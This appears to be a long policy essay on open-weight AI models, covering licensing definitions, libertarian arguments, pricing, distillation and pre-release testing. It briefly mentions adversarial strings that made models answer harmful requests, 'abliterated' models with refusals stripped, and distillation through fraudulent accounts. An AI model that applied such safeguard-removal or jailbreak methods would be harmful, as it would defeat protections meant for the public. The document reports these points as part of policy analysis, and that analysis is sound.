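*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Willison says Microsoft shepherded, begins with the history of software. It recounts how "open-source software pioneers" in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Their work now supports most of the internet, and the American military relies on it. The term "open-source" is an anachronism here, and Stallman, the best known of those pioneers, rejects it. The signatories adopted his movement's history without its ethics and argue from practical benefits.

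One benefit is that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. The precedent of free software applies well here, since copying weights, like copying code, costs almost nothing. Running a model costs more than running most free software, but the Open Source Initiative reports that this cost has fallen between sixfold and fiftyfold in three years for open models.

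The signatories also expect more competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders. This is convincing for hosting, because several companies can offer the same model and undercut one another, but less convincing for developing models. In 2024 Nobel and colleagues observed that Apple built the core of its operating systems from other people's open code, whereas nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3. Anyone trying would also have needed the training data and enormous computing power.

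The strongest claim is that open weights give customers control. A company with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. This control is close to Stallman's freedoms 0 and 1. Landay adds that a closed provider accumulates a customer's history over the years, which makes leaving steadily harder.

The letter also defends distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. GNU is a good precedent, since it was a rewritten version of AT&T's proprietary Unix system. But Stallman's programmers did not need AT&T's servers to write it, whereas distilling a closed model means sending it many questions, usually against its owner's terms of service. The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and want narrow laws against them.

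Finally, they argue that openness may make AI safer. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, and the letter says open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Whether attackers gain more than defenders depends on the particular danger, but the comparison with software holds only if Raymond's argument also applies to weights.

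The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask it to fund shared datasets and give startups and researchers more computing power, which few strict libertarians would support. AI companies have more reason to worry about restrictions than Linux developers did. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* recounts that the Defense Department once commissioned a study on whether to ban open-source software from its own systems, and that the study, published in 2003, advised against it. Nobody came close to outlawing such software in general, whereas some AI proposals would have made it impossible to release certain models. AI companies also have less history to draw on, because officials never believed that an operating system might help someone make a biological weapon.

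### Can many eyes find the faults in a model?

When a model's weights are published, thousands of people can test it at once, and they do find faults. Understanding a fault, another of the steps that Raymond and Torvalds described, is much harder because the weights are unreadable numbers. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training text included a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can't confirm that explanation without the training data.

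Repairs to model weights are also harder to share than repairs to source code. Engineers at Intel and AMD regularly send changes to Linux so that it works well on their chips, and the maintainers can read each change before accepting it. A change to a model's weights may alter billions of numbers. An outsider can fine-tune a model to correct one fault, but then has to retest it to see what else has changed, and combining two people's corrections may spoil both. Extra contributors add little work for Linux's maintainers because their changes are easy to check and combine, which is much less true of changes to weights.

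Nobel and colleagues go too far in saying that nobody can fork a model, meaning take it in a new direction independently of its developer, without the training data. In January 2025 DeepSeek retrained several of Alibaba's and Meta's open models on answers from its own R1, which made them far better at mathematics. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of people who manage open-source software in organisations, mention thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities. But people who adapt a model inherit its developer's choices of data and basic design, and they usually have to repeat their work when a better version comes out.

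Once software or model weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. Years after the Heartbleed bug became public, researchers were still finding unpatched servers. Most owners did install the patch, because the bug exposed their own secrets. A hospital whose model gives wrong drug doses would want a corrected version for the same reason, but someone using a model to write ransomware would not want to install better safeguards. The history of open-source software is therefore much better evidence about faults that harm users than about abilities that help users harm others.

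### What researchers can learn from weights alone

Landay calls publishing weights without the training data "open distribution". Researchers who have only the weights cannot trace how the training text shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or check how fairly it represented different groups. In his view, they can only guess at these things by observing the finished system from the outside.

A researcher who has a model's weights can look inside the network, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if the developer has since withdrawn it. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used open models to calculate strings of apparent gibberish that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. The developers of those closed models learned about a weakness in their own products from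 research that depended on someone else's weights, though would-be attackers learned about it too.

O'Brien argues that restricting Americans' access to open models would not make the models disappear, and would leave Americans less able to study and secure what the rest of the world uses. This is right about Kimi K3 and other models that are already public, but it is a weaker argument for publishing a new one, since a developer could give access to selected researchers only.

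Some research needs training data more than newer weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published its Pythia models with their training data and snapshots saved throughout training, so researchers can see roughly when a model learned something and from which text. However, the Pythia models are small and old, and findings from them may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

### The dispute over what counts as open-source AI

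The Open Source Initiative based its 2024 definition of open-source AI on Stallman's freedoms. It defined the "preferred form" for changing an AI system as the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. Developers have to say where others can get any data that is public or for sale. They may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it thoroughly.

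The Free Software Foundation goes further and says a machine-learning application is not free unless all its training data comes with the four freedoms, as FOSS Force reports. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to keep medical data private. The application would still be nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable", according to a passage quoted in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The post interprets this as a sign that the two organisations largely agree. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, was less certain and expected that finding an answer would take at least a decade.

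The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that training data is not source code. People wrote Linux line by line, and anyone can rebuild the same program from its source, whereas even a model's own developers struggle to repeat a training run and get the same result. The law also often lets a company train on data that it may not republish, so requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a niche. This argument is persuasive for hospital records but less so for text from the public web. For web text, the Initiative's definition does require developers to list their sources, which many will not do because they fear competitors and lawsuits.

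Companies have the opposite complaint, that the definition is too strict to be useful. When volunteers tested it, Pythia, OLMo and three other research models passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. In 2026, RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* surveyed 68 leading models, of which 28 were closed. Half of the other 40 had an open-source licence and half had a more restrictive one, but none met the standard for open-source AI. DeepSeek came closest, by publishing some of its training code.

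Developers can benefit from calling a model open source. The European Union's AI Act, for example, spares developers of open-source models some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. Critics accuse companies of "open washing", which means calling a model open source while withholding what others would need to reproduce it. One group has proposed a separate Open Weight Definition for such models, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”*.

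In May 2026 digital ministers from the G7 (2026) countries agreed on four labels, none of them binding.

| G7 label | What the developer publishes | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for training and running the model, all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, except for data that it is legally or technically impossible to share, which the developer describes | Open source |
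| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them | Restricts who may use the model, where or for what |

The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft these and accepts that the second label sets stricter limits than its own definition on when developers may withhold data. RedMonk thinks the G7 has in effect replaced "open-source AI" with "open weights", because no competitive model qualifies for the older term. It sees this as an advantage, since companies could then advertise openness without weakening what "open source" means for software.

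### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Many models fall into the G7's last category because their developers were trying to prevent harm. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses, such as harassment, malware and disinformation. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, nearly 650,000 of which had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had such restrictions, and about 62% had ordinary open-source licences. The team also ran a website where developers could build their own licence from a menu of clauses. Clauses against disinformation were among the most popular, while few people chose the ones about warfare.

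These licences conflict with freedom 0. They also break the sixth rule of the Open Source Definition, which has been the standard for software licences since 1998. That rule forbids discrimination against any field of use. Nobel and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's licence broke it by banning a list of uses. They found that the licence also broke a separate rule against excluding particular users, because it limits very large companies.

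In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported. According to a summary by the blogger wxie (2026), in *RAIL*, people who want software to reduce social injustice should oppose such restrictions. The company that writes a licence chooses which uses to ban, so a company that may forbid surveillance today could forbid criticism of its products in its next licence. Someone who combines five components may also have to obey five different lists of banned uses.

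The licences are also hard to enforce. McDuff and colleagues support them but say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Software can detect that a product contains a certain model, but it cannot easily detect how customers use it. A bank will probably obey the licence but a ransomware gang will not, so these licences have the least effect on the people most likely to cause serious harm.

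Free-software principles leave room for some precautions. Freedom 0 concerns permission to run a program, and the GNU Project says a program may reject certain inputs without violating it, because users are free to remove the restriction. A model that refuses dangerous requests is therefore acceptable, but only if people may retrain it to comply, which is what worries those who want limits. A safeguard that users could not remove would resemble the devices Stallman condemns for refusing to run modified software. But a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to release the model, without restricting anyone's use of a copy.

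The ban on use restrictions applies to licences, and governments can still make laws. The GNU Project tells developers not to write export controls into their licences, though it recognises that developers cannot override those controls. The Open Source Initiative calls government regulation of AI "a separate conversation". A person can consistently oppose any licence term that forbids using a model to build a weapon and still want the criminal law to forbid it.

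## The market-libertarian case: competition without prior permission

Market libertarians, unlike Stallman, do not think proprietary software wrongs its users. They think a company should be free to sell access to a model, give away the weights or keep the model to itself, and they expect customers to show which choice was sensible. They object to rules that require developers to get official approval first. Most also like open weights, because a free model puts pressure on companies that charge for theirs. Their support for open weights therefore depends on an economic prediction, and in July 2026 Dean Ball, who shares many of their assumptions, argued that the prediction was wrong.

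### Hayek, Stigler and Thierer

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and much of it would never reach a central planner. Prices let people act on that knowledge anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody in Washington can list what hospitals, translators and machine shops would do with a general-purpose model, so an official deciding whether to allow a release will see the dangers in a test report but not most of the uses that a refusal would prevent.

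Hayek recognised that his argument has a limit. Although the price of tin reflects its scarcity, the price of a model does not include the harm to third parties, such as patients whose hospital is hacked with its help. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a government could ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why regulation often benefits the industry it is supposed to restrain. A few companies gain a lot from a rule that keeps rivals out, so they lobby for it. Each customer loses only a little and so has no reason to study the rule. Stigler tested this on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks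 threatened the railways' business.

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, turned such ideas into a general rule for new technology. He calls it permissionless innovation, meaning that people should be able to create things without prior approval. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to a summary in the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

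Because of this exception, someone could accept Thierer's rule and still want to stop the release of a model that demonstrably helps people make a virus. The disagreement would then be about evidence, and a developer that isn't required to test its model may not have any.

### Accelerationists and think tanks

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought these arguments to AI in 2023. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story about Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. Andreessen cast AI-safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who ask for licensing as the bootleggers. He argued that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

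In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that October, he cited Hayek on knowledge and listed regulatory capture and the precautionary principle among his enemies. He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He is right that delay harms people, and regulators tend to overlook them because nobody can name them. But releasing a model can also harm people, and the manifesto offers no way to compare that harm with the harm from delay.

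One of the manifesto's "patron saints" is Beff Jezos, the online pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its founders argued that life and intelligence arose because matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use up energy, that markets continue this process, and that people should speed it up instead of trying to direct it. Most followers reduced this to a programme of fast progress, open models and no central control. The physics adds little to the case for that programme, since a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. It is also hard to reconcile with Hayek's view that markets are valuable because they let individuals pursue their own purposes.

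The think tanks are more cautious. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute has argued for applying existing law to AI before writing new rules. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* accepts that open models carry security risks and proposes voluntary federal guidelines and better ways to check where a model came from. It also asks whether restricting one company's model controls a dangerous ability or only determines who can easily get it.

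The main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered to a small group of organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code with older open models, Aisle by running many of them in parallel. This is good evidence that finding those flaws did not require Mythos, but weaker evidence that the restriction was pointless, because the firms were searching code in which Anthropic had already reported flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* adds that Mythos stands out for combining all the steps of an attack by itself and at scale, which is more than doing any one of them.

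### Punishing misuse instead of licensing development

Ramaswamy and Perault, writing for a16z, want the law to target whoever is mainly responsible for a harm. One organisation may train an open model, a second run it on its own machines, a third turn it into a service and a fourth sell a product to the public. Ramaswamy and Perault expect the seller to be responsible in most cases, and would not hold the open developer liable for what others do with the model. They would place most disclosure duties on whoever first trained the model, since a company that adapts someone else's model may not know what went into it.

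They also warn against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer cannot obey. For example, a law might require developers to revoke a licence, but open-source licences are irrevocable. California's SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. Ben Brooks, then at the model developer Stability AI, compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act applied to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, but a developer in Texas who publishes weights cannot know whether someone in Brooklyn is running them.

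These are good objections to badly written rules, and a legislator could meet most of them by redrafting. Brooks's comparison is less convincing, since paper does not help its buyer work out what to write. Punishment after the fact works best on people whom the police can find and who would mind being caught, so it suits fraud and harassment. It is much less effective against a foreign intelligence service or someone trying to start a pandemic. Amodei worries in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that a capable model could help make a virus quickly while a defence against it took years.

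### How far open models bring prices down

Open weights promise to restrain prices, because a company cannot overcharge for long if its customers can download something nearly as good. Research cited by Ramaswamy and Perault estimates that switching from closed models to open ones would have cut average prices by more than 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. The size of this unclaimed saving suggests that many customers thought the closed models were worth the higher price or found it hard to switch.

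By July 2026 the gap was smaller for the best models. The investor Tunguz compared prices per token, the fragments of text that models read and write, assuming nine tokens read for every one written. The median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's newer Sol, according to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. At Tunguz's nine-to-one ratio, Kimi averages $4.20 per million tokens and Sol $7.50. But Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, reports that Kimi uses significantly more tokens to reach an answer, and the saving would disappear if it needed about 1.8 times as many.

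Thompson thinks a shortage of computing power keeps prices high, because the leading American companies can sell everything they have the chips to produce. A free model cannot undercut them by much if nobody has spare chips to run it on. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers within days of K3's launch. Publishing the weights partly remedied this, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines.

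Open models probably hold prices down, but by less than one might expect of something called "free". They lower prices most for routine work that a small model can handle, and least for the hardest tasks, where customers still want the best model available.

### Compliance costs and exemptions

Regulation can weaken this competition without banning anything, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. If, for example, tests, paperwork and an outside audit cost $2 million a year, a developer with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance. A developer with $10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent, and might welcome the rule because it burdens smaller rivals more. An open-source developer quoted in an R Street Institute study warned that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not meet the licensing requirements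 then under discussion.

Many proposals would exempt small developers. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's later law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic wants mandatory testing only for "sufficiently capable" models, and considers models without dangerous abilities a public good, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. For a developer that has spent $100 million on training, the hypothetical $2 million would add 2% to that cost. The usual complaint about small developers is much weaker against proposals with such exemptions.

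Another objection remains, because most thresholds would still cover Moonshot, Mistral and Meta, the companies that hold down the price of the best models. Hobbyists do not have this effect. If a rule made such companies keep their weights private, an exempt startup would have no duties under the law but would lose the model it had planned to build on. The seriousness of this problem depends more on whether an open model can pass a test than on what the test costs.

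Officials can fairly easily check a threshold based on training cost or computing power, but both are poor guides to danger, and they get worse as developers learn to build capable models with less of either. A model's abilities are a better guide, but a developer may have to test the model to find out whether it is exempt from testing, which brings back some of the cost the exemption was meant to remove. A government that wanted to protect competition could pay for that first round of tests.

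### Who is trying to capture whom

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded to Kimi K3's release by warning against controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Critics mainly accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Mike Masnick points out in Techdirt (2026) that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. He wants open models to keep a few giant companies from taking over AI as they took over the web.

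The charge has some substance, because Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and mandatory testing, each of which would burden at least some of its competitors. But Stigler's theory predicts who will lobby for a rule, not whether the danger is real. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition whether or not drink was ruining people's lives. The government also shut down Anthropic's own models in June, which would be surprising if the company had captured its regulator.

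Stigler's reasoning applies equally to people who make the charge. Ramaswamy and Perault work for a firm that invests in startups, and they ask for a federal institute that would give startups and researchers affordable computing power, data and testing tools. Each taxpayer would pay a little, while a fairly small group of companies would gain a lot. The institute and safety testing may both still be good ideas, but one has to examine each policy to find out.

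### Ball's argument against a world of open weights

Ball, by then at OpenAI, posted six observations on X on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release. onusoz (2026), who disagreed with him, reposted the full text. Ball thought K3 was a very good model, about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026. His third and fourth observations caused the row. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further investment in AI infrastructure, and said that one probable outcome of a world dominated by them was "full AI communism".

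The first of these claims relies on an argument he made in June, while complaining that government delays were costing AI companies money. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a lab earns back the cost of a leading model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A strong open model shortens that period.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion developing a model and makes $2 billion a month from it, after running costs, until a free model of similar quality appears. If that takes eight months, the lab earns $16 billion and can pay for a successor. If it takes four, the lab earns $8 billion and loses $2 billion. Investors who expect a loss will not fund the next model. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, estimates that K3 cut the lead of closed models over open ones, or of American models over Chinese ones, from six to nine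 months to perhaps three to five.

Ball then argues that the state would pay for it and provide AI as "digital public infrastructure", as he says China proposes. He finds this prospect dystopian and says that every advocate of open weights he has met eventually conceded it. He writes that while he was in government, a surprising number of self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing at least $10 billion, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

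Ball called the idea of a ban "one of the dumber motifs" of the debate, and he thought models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous. He expected the administration to use vague official warnings to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models, and he thought this would be its best strategy. Many readers assumed he was speaking for his employer, OpenAI, but Mowshowitz replies that Ball made similar comments before he joined the company.

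*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lends some support to what Ball says about open-weight advocates. It argues that open-source AI will not democratise access or supply public goods unless public institutions step in. But people who ask for a subsidy do not always need one, and the lobbyists Ball met had an obvious reason to tell him there was no alternative.

### The replies

Kristian Stout, in Truth on the Market, answers that "a commodity is not communism". Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't reduce the amount available to others and nobody can be kept from using it. The state need not provide such goods, and private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software. Linux does many of the same jobs as Windows, yet investment continued. Companies made their money from Android phones, cloud computing and other products that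 a free operating system helped them sell.

Linux shows that a public good can attract private money, but its contributors could each do a small part of the work. By contrast, somebody has to pay for a large training run before anyone knows how good the model will be. Mowshowitz accepts that companies often give software away as infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but doubts that this could support AI investment at its current level.

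Stout also says that if customers prefer the free model, the better one is not worth its price to them. That doesn't follow, because a customer may badly want next year's model and still prefer to wait four months for a free equivalent. If enough customers do the same, nobody pays for a model that all of them wanted. This is the ordinary free-rider problem, and it is the strongest part of Ball's case.

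Thompson disputes the premise that an open rival eliminates the profits. Downloading K3 saves a company the cost of research, but it still has to pay for computing every time the model answers. When several suppliers sell the same thing, the price settles near the costs of the least efficient supplier that buyers still need, and the more efficient suppliers keep the difference as profit. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at unit costs of $10, $15 and $20, and buyers want 25 units at a price of $20. The lowest-cost supplier makes a profit of $100, the next makes $50 and the last makes nothing.

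He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are probably among the cheapest producers of high-quality answers, and he expects sales to grow much faster than training costs. They also learn from their users' requests, and programmers tend to stay with the coding tool they started on. These points make Ball's prediction less likely but don't refute it. The $100 in Thompson's example has to cover the cheapest supplier's research, but a company that only hosts someone else's open model has no such research to pay for.

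Lambert agrees with Ball that open models cut the labs' profits and will slow the arrival of the most powerful systems, but he welcomes this result. He argues that open models spread existing abilities through the economy and leave less power with a few companies, and that the slowdown gives everyone more time to deal with new dangers. This defence is awkward for an accelerationist to adopt and suits somebody worried about risk better.

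The evidence so far is against a strong version of Ball's claim. The largest American cloud companies sharply raised their spending on data centres in 2025, despite the shock of DeepSeek's R1 that January. K3 is a harder test of the claim because it came closer to the best closed models than most open models have.

Even if Ball is right about investment, the money could come from sources other than the state. Nvidia and the cloud companies profit when people run more AI, whoever owns the model, so they have a reason to fund open models. A developer can publish a model once its most profitable months are over, or require large commercial users to pay for a licence. Progress might also slow to whatever pace private investors will fund, which would disappoint accelerationists but would not amount to communism.

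Stout finds one version of the complaint more plausible, that China is dumping, or selling below cost to ruin foreign competitors. He doubts that even this would succeed, because a company that dumps must later raise its prices to recover its losses, which it can hardly do after giving its weights away. However, the profit could come from another industry. Thompson thinks China wants AI to be cheap because it leads in robotics and other physical industries that cheap AI would help. Even so, Stout's remedy would still make sense. He wants the government to prove underpricing and injury in an ordinary trade case. The vague warnings Ball predicted would let it avoid having to do so.

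### Distillation: learning from a rival or taking its property

The usual market solution to free riding is a property right, such as a patent, that lets an inventor charge for what others would otherwise copy. Distillation therefore divides people who agree about licensing. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, through a platform designed to avoid detection. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Truth on the Market, and said open source did not mean "open season on American IP". Anthropic had already reported that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

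How much distillation helped K3 is uncertain. Ball did not think it could explain the model's quality, and Lambert thought it helped relatively little at most. Thompson considered it a big advantage, because a lab can use a stronger model as a teacher instead of building its own training exercises from scratch.

Libertarians have long disagreed about whether ideas can be owned. Ayn Rand defended patents and copyrights as the basis of all property rights. Stephan Kinsella, a patent lawyer, argued in *Against Intellectual Property* (2001) that property exists to settle conflicts over scarce things, and that an idea is not scarce because copying it leaves the original owner with as much as before. Rand's view implies that Moonshot took the product of Anthropic's work, while Kinsella's implies that Anthropic still has its model and has lost only some customers.

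Both could condemn the fake accounts, since fraud is wrong on almost any libertarian theory. The harder case is a customer who pays the full price, uses a real name and trains a competing model on the answers. American copyright law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship, so the lab relies mainly on its terms of service, which bind the customer who accepted them but not ordinarily a stranger who later downloads the new model.

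Thompson would remove even that protection. He proposes an American law that would confirm developers' right to train on data they collect and would forbid terms of service that prohibit distillation, at least for American companies. He reasons that because the labs trained on everyone else's writing, others should be able to train on the labs' outputs. He also argues that the present rules favour China. American open-weight developers obey the labs' terms while Chinese developers often do not, and some Americans then get the same knowledge second-hand by training on Chinese models.

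The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but his remedy would override contracts that both sides entered freely, which should trouble a market libertarian. It would also shorten the profitable months that Ball worries about, so it is safe only if Thompson is right that the labs can prosper without them. A less drastic solution is for labs to sell the right to distil their models at a price that reflects what they expect to lose. They might refuse to sell to their closest competitors, but they would have a reason to sell to everyone else.

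The July letter that Nvidia published avoids the choice by not specifying which ways of learning from a closed model are unlawful. OpenAI, which had warned against distillation, was able to sign it.

Stout would leave most of the policing to the labs, which can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of questions long before a regulator can. He also fears that restricting open models would protect the labs from the consequences of their poor security. The government's tools are also badly suited to the job. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop an American from downloading K3. The main sanctions law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

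## The case for testing and limits before release

Thierer and Hayek both left room for limits on specific dangers, and people who want limits on release rely on similar exceptions. They argue that someone has to look for these dangers before a developer publishes the weights, because little can be done about them afterwards. Few of them ask for a ban on open weights, although their opponents often accuse them of wanting one.

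### A mistake nobody can reverse

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A regulator that mistakenly delays a harmless model can allow its release three months later, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once the weights are public.

Suppose a three-month test costs the public $3 billion in lost benefits, an attack the model made possible would cost $500 billion, and the test would catch a dangerous model 60% of the time. The test is worth its cost if the model has more than a 1% chance of leading to such an attack, because 1% of $500 billion, multiplied by 0.6, is $3 billion. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out what people lose when a regulator blocks a safe model. But it shows how two people who reason the same way can disagree about testing if one puts the chance of an attack at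 5% and the other at 0.1%.

A developer cannot rely on the safeguards it trains into an open model. Since OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, people have published hundreds of "abliterated" versions, which no longer refuse requests, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Özcan and her co-authors cite research showing that well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they retrain it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often fail to detect the damage.

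People can also get around the safeguards on closed models. The Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi, who depends on open models for his research, accepts this but still sees a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet (Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*).

Someone who downloads a model can decide whether to trust it, but the people who would suffer most from a dangerous release, such as patients whose hospital records it helps to steal, have no say. Attackers may also have a lasting advantage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that they can reuse a working method indefinitely and need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. Software companies can at least release a fix within days. The response would be slower in Amodei's biological example, where he treats Operation Warp Speed, the American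 programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines, as the best case.

The best counterexample is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals to test their hacking ability. OpenAI took about ten days to notice the attack. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model, helped the defenders by reviewing more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, according to The Next Web.

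This is good evidence that closed weights don't guarantee safety and that defenders sometimes need open models. It is weaker evidence against testing, since GLM-5.2 might well have passed a test. It suggests that a developer should have to test and contain a powerful model before using it internally, as well as before selling or publishing it.

### The argument from libertarian premises

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle gives the state a reason to act, though libertarians usually cite it as a limit on the state. Mill applied it to risk as well as to harm that has already happened. He thought conduct was no longer a matter of individual liberty when it created "a definite risk of damage" to another person or the public.

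On this view, people may run whatever they like on their own machines and risk their own lives. But someone who publishes a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus puts millions of others at risk without their consent, and could never compensate them. Even people who want a very small state usually expect it to protect them from that kind of danger. The argument doesn't require officials to know how to run an AI industry, and it gives no reason to restrict a model that can harm only its user.

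Libertarians can object that the developer has not attacked anyone. A criminal has to choose to misuse the model, and libertarians normally hold that person responsible. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted to abolish the state, argued in 1982 that force is justified only against an aggressive act that has begun or is immediately threatened. By that standard, publishing weights is innocent however dangerous they are. Few people would fully accept this standard, because it would also mean that no one could force a neighbour to stop storing explosives carelessly until they were about to explode.

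Mill discussed a closer case, the sale of poisons. People buy them for useful purposes as well as for murder, so a ban would also hurt honest buyers. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He also warned that governments abuse their power to prevent crime more easily than their power to punish it.

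Mill's register is a better precedent for controlled access than for an official licence. A closed developer can keep such a register, as can a laboratory that gives weights only to researchers it has identified. A public download leaves no useful record of who ends up with a copy. Still, Mill was thinking of crimes with a few victims each, and the case for stopping a sale altogether gets stronger with the number of people one buyer could kill.

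In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick allowed the prohibition of some risky activities, but argued for compensating people who are disadvantaged because they may not do what others ordinarily do. His example was a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. A follower of Nozick could therefore accept a limit on releasing weights and ask the public to compensate small developers or researchers who lose by it. Most current proposals exempt small developers, but few would compensate anyone who is not exempt.

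These arguments support restricting a model's release only if there is evidence that the particular model is dangerous. Without that condition, the harm principle would justify restricting almost anything, since somebody can misuse almost anything. Testing provides the evidence, but a mandatory test is a small act of coercion against a developer who may be harmless. Libertarians accept similar checks elsewhere, such as court-ordered searches based on reasonable suspicion. That standard would arguably justify mandatory tests for models near the frontier in hacking or biology, but not for small translation models.

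### What Amodei asked for

In Anthropic's post of 27 July 2026, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and he agreed with much of the industry letter. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He considers publication of the weights irrelevant to this danger, because the worst model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

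His second worry is that people will use powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he rejects a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

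Amodei asks for three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese labs build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

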